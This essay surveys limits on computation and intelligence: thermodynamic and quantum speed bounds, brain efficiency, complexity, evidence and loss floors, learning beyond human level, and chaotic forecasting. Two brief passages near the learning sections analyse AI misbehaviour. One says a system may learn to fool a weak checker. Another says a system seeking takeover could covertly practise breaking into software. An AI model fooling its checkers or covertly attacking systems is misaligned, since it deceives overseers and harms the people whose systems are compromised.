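Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. For any x that isn't negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every energy level gives:

Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

E is the average energy, and Im S is the imaginary part of the overlap, which contains the sine terms. When the states are fully distinguishable, both parts of S are 0. Then 4Et/h must be at least 1, which gives the Margolus–Levitin limit:

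t ≥ h/4E, or at most 4E/h steps per second

One joule of energy in a computer's logic gates would allow about 6 × 10^33 steps a second. Lloyd points out that this total does not depend on how many gates share the energy. If a million gates split it equally, each would run a million times slower than a single gate that had it all.

The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. A mass m has energy mc², where c is the speed of light, and dividing an energy by h gives a rate:

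bits per second ≤ mc²/h

Bremermann's limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics have found several faults in Bremermann's reasoning, including a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time. But his number was close, since putting mc² into the Margolus–Levitin formula gives exactly four times as much.

The Landauer limit is much more restrictive than either of these for warm computers that erase bits. A gate that held only the 3 × 10^−21 joules needed to erase one bit at body temperature could change state 18 trillion times a second.

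### Size and the speed of light

A device with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on this number by imagining what would happen if someone dropped the device into a black hole. The device's entropy would vanish from the outside world, but total entropy can't fall, so the black hole's own entropy would have to rise by at least as much. A black hole's entropy depends on its surface area. If someone lowered in a device of radius R and energy E as gently as possible, it would rise by only 2πkRE/ħc, where ħ is h/2π. The device can't have contained more entropy than that. Dividing by k ln 2 converts the result to bits:

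bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

For a one-kilogram device with a volume of one liter, the Bekenstein limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can work together. A signal needs at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, or about a third of a billionth of a second if the machine is 10 centimeters across. Cannell calculates in *Brain Efficiency* that a processor with a memory of that size could manage only a few billion steps a second if each step needed an item from a random place in the memory. Faster transistors would not raise that limit, so to do more per second the machine would have to be smaller or do many things at once.

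### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd used these limits to estimate what a one-kilogram, one-liter computer could do. Its energy is mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so by the Margolus–Levitin formula it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. He estimated its memory at about 2 × 10^31 bits, far below Bekenstein's limit. Each bit could flip roughly ten billion times in the time a signal takes to cross the machine.

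No one expects to build this laptop. Almost all the energy of an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles, where it does no computing. To compute with that energy, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. It would hold as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb, and Lloyd says its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to contain or program such a computer.

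The laptop would also need to correct its errors and get rid of the heat this produced. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, which is slightly more than the Sun's output.

Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit in each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations a second. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit would require about 3 × 10^19 watts, over 100 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since even a smaller machine with 10^23 bits would need thousands of years to read its whole memory in sequence at a trillion bits a second.

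### More steps for the same energy

Lloyd's estimate assumes that each operation takes the computer to a new, fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, shows that a quantum computer could instead perform a great many steps while passing through only a few distinguishable states. He doesn't dispute the Margolus–Levitin theorem, which physicists still treat as a fundamental limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) works out exactly which systems can reach that limit.

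His theoretical design has one set of quantum bits for the computation and another that serves as a clock, recording which step the computation has reached. The clock can be in a blend of many readings at once. For a computation of G steps, the blend covers about G readings and moves along the clock like a broad wave. Idle steps before and after the real ones ensure that the wave starts before the first real step and, with high probability, finishes after the last. The machine passes through essentially three distinguishable states during the whole run, however large G is.

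A broad wave also needs very little energy. As G increases, the energy falls in proportion to 1/G² but the speed falls only in proportion to 1/G. The number of steps per second for each joule therefore rises in proportion to G, with no maximum. (Jordan writes the Margolus–Levitin time as h/2E, twice the value derived above, but a factor of two doesn't affect the argument.)

The machine does not get faster in absolute terms, and in the simplest version its clock needs about one extra quantum bit for every step. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit the speed of computation. A limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel. Bekenstein's limit and the speed of light are limits of this kind, so Jordan's result doesn't make unlimited computing possible. But it means that 5 × 10^50 operations a second is not a proven maximum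 for one kilogram, and the true limit might be higher.

### How far the brain is from the Landauer limit

We can compare the brain with a computer that runs on the same power at the same temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts at 310 K, so the Landauer limit allows:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

To turn erasures into FLOP, we need to know how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about 10. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit answer loses at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. At 10 bits per FLOP, an ideal 20-watt computer could perform about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

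In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He considered estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. These estimates come mainly from counting the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal.

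An ideal computer could therefore do about 700,000 times as much computation as the brain on Carlsmith's central estimate, a gap of almost six orders of magnitude. Across his range of estimates, the gap is about four to eight orders of magnitude.

The assumption of 10 erasures is optimistic by present standards. Carlsmith cites an estimate that even the most efficient digital circuits of the usual kind need 512 erasures to multiply two 8-bit numbers. Another source gives 3,000 transistors for the same job, with roughly one erasure each. Here is how the gap changes:

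| Erasures per FLOP | FLOP/s on 20 watts | Gap if the brain needs 10^13 | Gap if it needs 10^15 | Gap if it needs 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 × 10^20 | 70 million | 700,000 | 7,000 |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1.3 million | 13,000 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 20 |

The gap never closes, though in the bottom right corner it is little more than one order of magnitude.

The brain does not perform FLOP, so the comparison is inexact. The brain might do something that erases few bits but would take many FLOP to imitate. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a new bridge would need from the amount of mortar in an old one. The mortar sets a maximum only if the old bridge is made of brick. Several experts told Carlsmith that the brain was unlikely to work in a way that caused this problem. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception mostly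 consists of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to an answer such as whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right.

Measurements of energy use also suggest that the brain is far from the limit. A typical spike in the cortex gives off 10 billion to 100 billion times kT. The physicist David Wolpert described this to Carlsmith as a lot of complicated machinery for passing on a single bit.

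### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Yudkowsky came to a similar conclusion, putting the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison, because no practical machine could work with only kT ln 2 per bit. In *Brain Efficiency*, he adds up three costs that he thinks a brain or an ordinary computer has to pay:

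- *Reliability.* A bit that holds only kT ln 2 of energy is useless, because random heat would flip it about half the time. More energy makes errors rarer, and Cannell thinks a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^−19 joules), or about 50 times as much.
- *Wiring.* He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometer long and assumes that each bit costs up to 1 electronvolt per segment. At 10 bits a second, the brain's wiring would then need about 1 watt.
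- *Synapses.* A synapse combines signals by letting charged particles through, and precision takes a lot of particles. He estimates that the brain's synapses need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

The total is about a tenth of what the brain uses, so Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

In the blog post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil disputed all three points. A reliable bit does need more energy, but the machine can recover most of it afterwards, and physics requires it to lose only kT ln 2. A machine also doesn't have to multiply the way synapses do. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's version. As for wiring, moving a bit doesn't require erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space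 carries its data any distance without using energy.

The figure of 0.32 electronvolts counts only the 16 bits of input. Cannell rightly objects that a real multiplier needs many internal parts, but even 512 erasures at the Landauer limit take only about 10 electronvolts. Most of the difference comes from whether the machine has to dissipate the energy of each bit.

Cannell answered that ordinary computers, like brains, do throw that energy away. Optical signals avoid most of the loss in wires, but he thinks optical parts are too large for the short connections inside a chip, and that superconducting wires are impractical for the foreseeable future. He also agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he accepts that the brain may be many orders of magnitude from the limit for a hypothetical reversible computer, which wouldn't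 erase bits. But he denies that anyone could build a brain-like machine that used a millionth of the energy without becoming much larger, slower or more fragile.

Cannell's estimate for wires is also uncertain. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of an ordinary network cable, which carries 10 billion bits a second over 100 meters and needs 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 20 to 50 times less energy per bit, over the same distance, than Cannell's figure for reliable wires. The example shows that his figure is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show that a brain-sized machine could do as well, because a network cable is much thicker than a nerve fiber.

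Another commenter objected that the brain may compute efficiently and still do more computation than thought requires. Cannell doubts that a conventional computer could do everything the brain does with several orders of magnitude less energy. His estimates for wires and synapses can't settle whether thought requires all of the brain's computation, because they start from the signals the brain actually sends.

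Even if Cannell is right about energy, a machine can be useful while being far less energy-efficient than a brain. He calculates that 1,000 brain-sized AI systems could run on about 1,000 chips at one kilowatt each. They would be 100 times less efficient than brains, but he says this hardly matters because human workers cost tens of thousands of times more than the energy they use.

Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running a million times faster than a brain would use about 10 megawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,000 an hour, or about $9 for each of the 114 years of thinking the machine would do in that hour. He points out that a brain-sized machine using that much power would get hotter than the surface of the Sun, but he assumes that the heat has to escape from the machine's surface. A commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total cross-section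 of 100 square centimeters could carry away 400 megawatts.

The brain can therefore be close to the limit for one kind of machine and still be several orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit. Cannell's argument gives good reason to doubt that engineers could close that gap quickly with conventional chips, but it doesn't show that thought needs as much energy as the brain uses.

### Computing without erasing

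The Landauer limit applies only to erased bits, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. Some operations already erase nothing. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so we can always work out the input from the output. But AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the operation loses information.

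The Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, can compute AND without losing information. It passes its first two inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs. Toffoli gates alone can carry out any logical calculation.

A computer that never erased anything would soon fill up with intermediate results. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to avoid this. The computer works out the answer, copies it to a blank part of its memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns everything else to its starting state. Carlsmith thinks the extra time and circuitry this takes are fairly manageable, though he notes some continuing controversy over whether repeatedly reading inputs and writing outputs forces the computer to erase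 bits. Correcting random errors also means erasing information, so any real computer would give off some heat.

The harder problem is the hardware. An ordinary chip represents a 1 by charging a wire to voltage V, and each time it does so it wastes about ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually over a time t and later returns the charge to the power supply. If the wire has resistance R and t is much longer than RC, the loss is about:

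(RC/t) × CV²

A reversible computer loses half as much energy if it takes twice as long over a computation. Michael Frank, a leading researcher in the field, told Carlsmith that this trade-off between speed and energy was the biggest challenge. He also said that useful reversible machines would need far more precise engineering than today's best devices.

Prototypes have shown that the principle works on a small scale. Lloyd wrote in 2000 that engineers had built reversible circuits that wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones. In 2014, researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a reversible logic gate with superconducting parts, which must be kept within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing reported that a silicon test chip had recovered some of the energy its circuits used.

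These results are still far from a computer that uses less energy than the Landauer limit. By Carlsmith's figures, digital computers in 2020 used at least 100,000 times the minimum for each bit they erased. A chip that recovered 99% of that energy would still use 1,000 times the minimum. Reversible computing is a good reason not to treat the Landauer limit as final, but it does not yet justify expecting machines to pass it.

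### What the computation is for

All these laws limit how much a machine can compute, and none of them tells us what it could achieve with that computation.

Carlsmith's central estimate of the human brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP/s. A computer with that power could perform nearly 2 × 10^17 FLOP in the three minutes someone might spend multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head. A good calculator needs only a few steps to get the answer, so the brain's computation is poorly organized for arithmetic.

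Extra computation can also achieve surprisingly little. Suppose a program plays a board game by examining every possible line of play, with 30 legal moves at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times as much computation. The ideal 20-watt computer can do 700,000 times as much computation as the brain, but that increase would not quite let the program look four turns further.

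## What can be computed, learned and predicted at all

The work needed to solve many useful problems grows as steeply as it does in that board game, and a few problems have no general solution at all. In other cases, a thinker lacks the evidence or is trying to predict a future that depends on differences too small to measure. Faster hardware removes none of these limits, which apply equally to brains and machines.

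### Questions that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about this second program, so it doesn't work for every program.

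In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether a program ever gives a wrong answer. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye infers that a superintelligence could predict what another will do only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as the original uses.

This goes further than the theorem, which rules out only a single method that works for all programs. A program that adds up every whole number from 1 to a trillion takes a trillion steps, but anyone who knows that the total is n(n + 1)/2 can predict its output in three steps. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to analyze. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 9,000 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. A more capable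 mind could presumably do such work faster and for larger programs, though never for every program.

### When each added item doubles the work

Suppose a charity can find the best combination of projects to fund only by comparing every combination. With n projects there are 2^n combinations, so each added project doubles the work. A computer a million times more powerful could handle only about 20 more projects, because 2^20 is about a million.

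The benefit of more computing power therefore depends on how fast the work grows. Suppose a computer can just manage a problem of size 100 today:

| Work needed for size n | Largest size with a million times the computing power |
|---|---|
| n | 100 million |
| n² | 100,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 120 |

A better method can help much more than a better computer. For one well-known type of logic puzzle, checking every possible answer to a puzzle of size n takes 2^n steps, but researchers have found methods that take about 1.31^n. With these methods, the computing power needed to check every answer to a puzzle of size 100 could solve one of size 256. Inventing such methods takes intelligence, so the slow growth in the last row of the table limits the gains from hardware more than the gains from intelligence.

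There may be a limit to how good the methods can get. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer that fast. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Raye says that if they are right, this limit applies to every possible reasoner.

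### Hard in the worst case, often manageable in practice

A proof that a problem is hard usually means that every method will be slow on at least some cases. Those cases may be rare, and a nearly perfect answer may still be easy to find. A standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. For 20 cities there are already about 60 million billion possible round trips, and no known method is fast for every map. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. For a map of 1.9 million towns around the world, they have a route at most 0.05% longer than the best possible.

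Protein structure is a more important example. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, and trying them all at 10 trillion a second would take about 10^27 years. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the best fold is at least as hard as any NP problem, even in a simplified model where the chain bends only along the lines of a grid.

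AlphaFold nevertheless predicts most protein shapes well. In a 2020 contest that used newly measured structures, its typical error was about the width of an atom. It had learned which shapes real chains tend to take from about 170,000 known structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species, so it did not have to search through every shape. Real proteins are also mostly easy cases, because evolution favors proteins that fold quickly and reliably. The 1998 proof covers every chain that anyone could write down, so it did not rule out a machine that predicts the shapes of real proteins well.

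Raye makes a similar leap from all possible cases to the real ones, citing a theorem that almost all strings of bits have no description shorter than themselves and concluding that history, turbulence and ecology offer few shortcuts. The theorem follows from counting. There are fewer than 2^990 descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits can have one. But the strings that describe the real world aren't a random sample of all possible strings. A good compression program can shrink English text to about a quarter of its size, because English is full of patterns.

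Some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case, and modern ciphers depend on this. A cipher may use a secret key of 256 bits. Even Lloyd's ultimate laptop, testing a key with each of its 5 × 10^50 operations a second, would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try them all. A quantum computer could reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root, but doubling the length of the key would restore the protection. Nobody has proved that these ciphers can't be broken faster, though decades of attempts have failed. An intelligent attacker would be more likely to steal the key or trick its owner than to try to break the cipher.

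### What one bit of evidence can do

A thinker with unlimited computing power would still need evidence. One bit of evidence can at best cut the possibilities in half, so the number of bits needed to single out one of N equally likely possibilities is:

bits needed = log₂ N

No thinker can expect to gain more than one bit of information from a yes-or-no answer. Twenty such answers can single out one of about a million possibilities, and 33 can single out any person on Earth. A lucky answer can give more than one bit. If someone has picked a number from 1 to 8 at random, a yes to "Is it 3?" rules out seven numbers. But the answer is usually no, so the question gains only 0.54 bits on average.

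This leaves room for reasoners better than people, who waste much of the evidence they get. Suppose each observation contains one bit of information about which of a billion theories is true, and a person extracts only a tenth of it. The person would need about 300 observations to find the true theory, and an ideal reasoner would need about 30. But even the ideal reasoner couldn't reliably find it after 10 observations, however long it thought.

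### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence would need very little evidence. He wrote that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, his theory of gravity. The blogger titotal later quoted Yudkowsky's passage and examined whether the claim was possible.

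The claim comes from Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, in which scientists receive a signal from space one bit at a time. After 16,384 bits, the signal starts to repeat approximately. When the scientists divide it into groups of 32 bits, each group closely resembles the next one and the one 512 groups later. They guess that the signal is a picture with 512 points in each row, since 512 × 32 = 16,384. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein inferred only a tiny part of what he could have from his evidence.

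Counting bits does not refute the claim. A simple webcam frame has 640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each, so three frames contain about 22 million bits. A program for the basic equations of gravity could be thousands of times shorter.

But most of those bits describe the apple, the lighting and the background, and few concern gravity. Three frames give three positions of the apple, which are enough to calculate one acceleration. Showing that the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also disagree about a falling apple by less than one part in a billion, while a webcam can locate the apple to perhaps one part in a thousand. The frames therefore give no reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, which is simpler to write down.

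Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would consider Einstein's theory, which is almost trivial for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction considers every possible program from the start, so it would include general relativity before seeing any frames. A real machine can't do that. If the theory took 1,000 bits to write down, finding it by trying every shorter program first would take up to 2^1000 attempts. The claim is defensible for a reasoner with unlimited computation but much weaker for anything engineers could build. A real AI system would also start with all of published physics, so the number of new experiments it would need to go further matters more.

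Some questions about cause and effect can't be answered by observation alone. A barometer falls before a storm, and someone who only watched barometers and storms could not tell whether the falling needle causes the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand would settle the question. Raye cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's proof that different causes can produce the same observational data, however much of it there is, and argues that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all of humanity's data would still face a limit on what it could learn. Raye is right that there would be a limit, but it might be high, because that data includes the results of millions of experiments.

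### An error that more training cannot remove

Language models provide a measured example of how data and computation limit learning. Developers train such a model to predict the next token in a text, and its *loss* is a measure of how surprised it is on average by the actual one. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss fell smoothly as models and their training data grew. Their formula for language had no floor, although they expected the trend to level off eventually. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that does have one:

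L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, leaving an irreducible error of 1.69. That is the uncertainty of a choice among about five equally likely tokens. Even a perfect predictor can't know whether a stranger's next sentence will be about a dog or a cat.

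Hoffmann's team used the work to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of data. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94, only 0.25 above the floor. Making both the model and the data 100 times larger, which would take 10,000 times as much computation, would reduce the loss to about 1.75.

Other researchers later corrected both results. Kaplan's team had recommended using most extra computation to train larger models, but Hoffmann's team found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI extracted the data from Hoffmann's published charts and found that his team's formula fit it poorly. Their corrected formula has a floor of 1.82, about 0.16 below Chinchilla. This makes the estimated gap about a third smaller, which shows how uncertain the floor is. Nobody has measured the floor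 directly, and it would differ for another collection of texts.

A model close to this floor can still be far from the limit of what a mind could do. Suppose one token in every 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and the probability the model gives to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Most of the remaining loss comes from ordinary words that nobody could predict, so the last small reductions in loss may reflect much of the most valuable knowledge.

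### Does learning from people stop at the human level?

A system that learns to imitate people might seem unable to surpass them. *Limits to Learning*, an essay about AI and human culture, argues that data fundamentally limits any type of intelligence. On this view, people seem so much more intelligent than chimpanzees mainly because they copy useful ideas from one another. The essay notes that people in the West used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without inventing the more convenient system that came from India. It concludes that a machine that has learned everything in its culture will also have to progress slowly, by trial and error.

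The example is good, but it allows a ceiling above the level of any individual. A language model can learn from far more text than anyone could read, so it can combine knowledge that no single person has. If one specialist knows a chemical's side effects and another knows which patients are sensitive to them, a system trained on both specialists' writing could connect the facts before the two meet.

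Imitation can also remove mistakes. Suppose each of 101 chess players finds the best move 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not play much better than they did. Voting removes only mistakes that players don't share, so it can't produce ideas that none of them had.

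Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. An author can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write the product followed by the primes. A model that predicts the primes from the product has to solve a much harder problem. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that human ability is therefore not an upper limit on the skill that predicting human text can require. He is right about the task, but a model may never learn its hardest parts, and ordinary training does little to make it write better than the people it predicts.

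Training by trial and reward does not require human examples. The system tries many answers, a program checks them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training, which used no human solutions, had raised a model's score on a difficult school mathematics contest from about 16% to 71%. But later that year researchers at Tsinghua University reported that models without the reward training often solved at least as many problems if they had hundreds of attempts. This suggests the rewards had mainly made existing abilities more reliable, though researchers at Nvidia found that longer training could also add new ones.

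A system that learns from rewards gets at most one bit of information from each result of "right" or "wrong", and much less if it almost always fails. With a success rate of one in a million, it needs nearly 50,000 attempts on average to gain a single bit. Training it to imitate people first raises the success rate enough for rewards to become useful. How much the system can then improve depends on the checker. A program can verify a mathematical proof of any difficulty, but no program can immediately check whether a new law will reduce crime. If the checker is poor, the system may learn to fool it instead of solving the problem.

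*Limits to Learning* accepts that machines quickly surpassed people in Go by playing against themselves, but denies that this could happen in the real world, where a system that wanted to take over would have to try, and "conspicuously" fail, before it succeeded. This is a serious obstacle to plans that depend on something nobody has done before, but a smaller one when the system can practice each part separately. For example, a program can practice breaking into copies of common software without anyone noticing.

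### Why small errors ruin long forecasts

Even with perfect knowledge of the laws of nature, nobody can measure the present exactly, and in a *chaotic* system small errors grow exponentially. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and at each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and moves the rest one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits can say for 20 steps whether the number is above or below a half. After that they can only guess, however intelligent they are, because each step uses up one bit of what they knew.

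The weather behaves in a similar way, but its errors take days to double. In the global models that the meteorologist Lorenz (1975) described, they generally doubled every two to four days. If T is the doubling time, a forecast remains useful for:

T × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error)

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by about 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2^10. Measurements a million times more precise would extend it by about 40. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, and use chaos to argue that some important skills have a low ceiling for any intelligence. Even if all other measurements were perfect, random thermal and quantum effects would introduce small errors that no instrument could remove.

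People can still predict some features of a chaotic system. We know that next July in Paris will be warmer on average than January, even though we can't say whether it will rain on a particular day. Forecasters at the European weather center ECMWF reported that by 2013 they could predict a large pattern of tropical rainfall about 27 days ahead, and monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. They add that in more complicated systems the averages can also shift unpredictably, so predicting them may be no easier than predicting the details.

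*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behavior unpredictable. This would make it harder for a machine to control people precisely over a long time, and might also make it much harder to copy a brain in software. One commenter doubts that chaos makes human-level AI harder to build, arguing that if chaos does anything useful in the brain, a program could use random numbers for the same purpose. That seems right for building a mind that thinks as well as a person, though not for predicting what a particular person will do.

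### A horizon that better instruments cannot move

In an ordinary chaotic system, a more accurate measurement always lets us predict somewhat further ahead. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere, where two almost identical states could become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. In his model, forecasters could predict individual clouds about an hour ahead, large weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

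Small swirls of air change faster than large ones. In turbulent air, the typical speed of a swirl grows with the cube root of its size. Its turnover time is its size divided by its speed, so that time grows with the two-thirds power of its size. A swirl half as large turns over in 63% of the time. In *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, Palmer assumes that an error needs about one turnover to spread to swirls twice as large. The total time for an error to grow from tiny swirls to large ones is then the sum of the turnover times at each size, which are shorter for smaller swirls.

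Suppose the last step, from weather systems 500 kilometers across to those 1,000 kilometers across, takes four days. The steps before it take 2.5 days, 1.6 days, 1 day and so on:

4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1 + 0.6 + … ≈ 10.8 days

Measuring swirls about a kilometer across would allow a forecast of 10.7 days. Measuring swirls a thousand times smaller, about a meter across, would add only two and a half hours, and no finer measurement could extend the forecast past 10.8 days. This limit is much stricter than the one in ordinary chaos, where a thousandfold improvement in precision added 20 days.

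Nobody has proved that the real atmosphere has such a horizon. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) calls it an open question whether the standard equations for a moving fluid have this property, though it finds evidence for something like it in weather models and forecasts. It also describes the effect as intermittent, so some days are more predictable than others. Lorenz's own model matched the atmosphere poorly in one respect. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a pattern of turbulence that does not belong with them. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in measuring large weather patterns often limit forecasts before errors from the smallest scales do.

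### Testing the two-week limit

Meteorologists have long put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, tested this limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on 37 years of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere. They then compared it with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and ran the forecast again with those changes, repeating this process many times.

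Adjusting the starting states cut forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in each of the 732 forecasts. A smaller set of forecasts, run with more precise arithmetic, remained useful for about 27 days and kept some measurable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in records of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim conclude that some starting states let a model follow the real weather far beyond two weeks, and that the atmosphere's large patterns are probably at least that predictable.

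No forecaster could have used the method at the time, because it relies on knowing the weather that followed. The changes may also have corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the record. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.

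In a second study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast itself as well as the starting states. Adjusting either one alone improved the forecasts by similar amounts, so a better forecast doesn't show whether the original error came from the model or the starting state. They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%. Some of that agreement is built in, because changes that didn't help Pangu-Weather were rejected. Still, it suggests that part of the improvement came from a more accurate estimate of the state of the atmosphere.

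A deeper problem is that these AI models may lack the process that Lorenz described. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tiny errors grow much too slowly in them, and traced this to training data that leaves out small, fast motions. They trained one AI model on only the large motions of a simplified mathematical atmosphere and another on all its motions. The second model reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves an hour at a time had more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add errors, so this comparison is harder to interpret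 than the one with the simplified atmosphere.

A model without fast-growing small errors can't show that such errors are harmless in the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts followed the real weather, not a simulation, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large patterns. A weak effect would explain their results, but so would a starting state, chosen with hindsight, that happens to offset what the small motions later did. The two-week limit is now less certain, but no one has yet used this method to beat it in a real forecast.

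A limit calculated for one method may not apply to others. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that learning to forecast the weather from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records, but AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Modern networks instead learn general rules that apply to days unlike any in the records.

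### Steering without predicting

Controlling a system often takes much less foresight than predicting it. Suppose an unstable aircraft's deviation from its course doubles every second. To predict its position a minute ahead, an engineer would have to know its starting position about 10^18 times more precisely than the prediction. If an autopilot measures and corrects the deviation ten times a second, the deviation grows only 7% between corrections. In principle, the autopilot needs just over one bit of new information for each doubling, a tiny amount for an electronic sensor.

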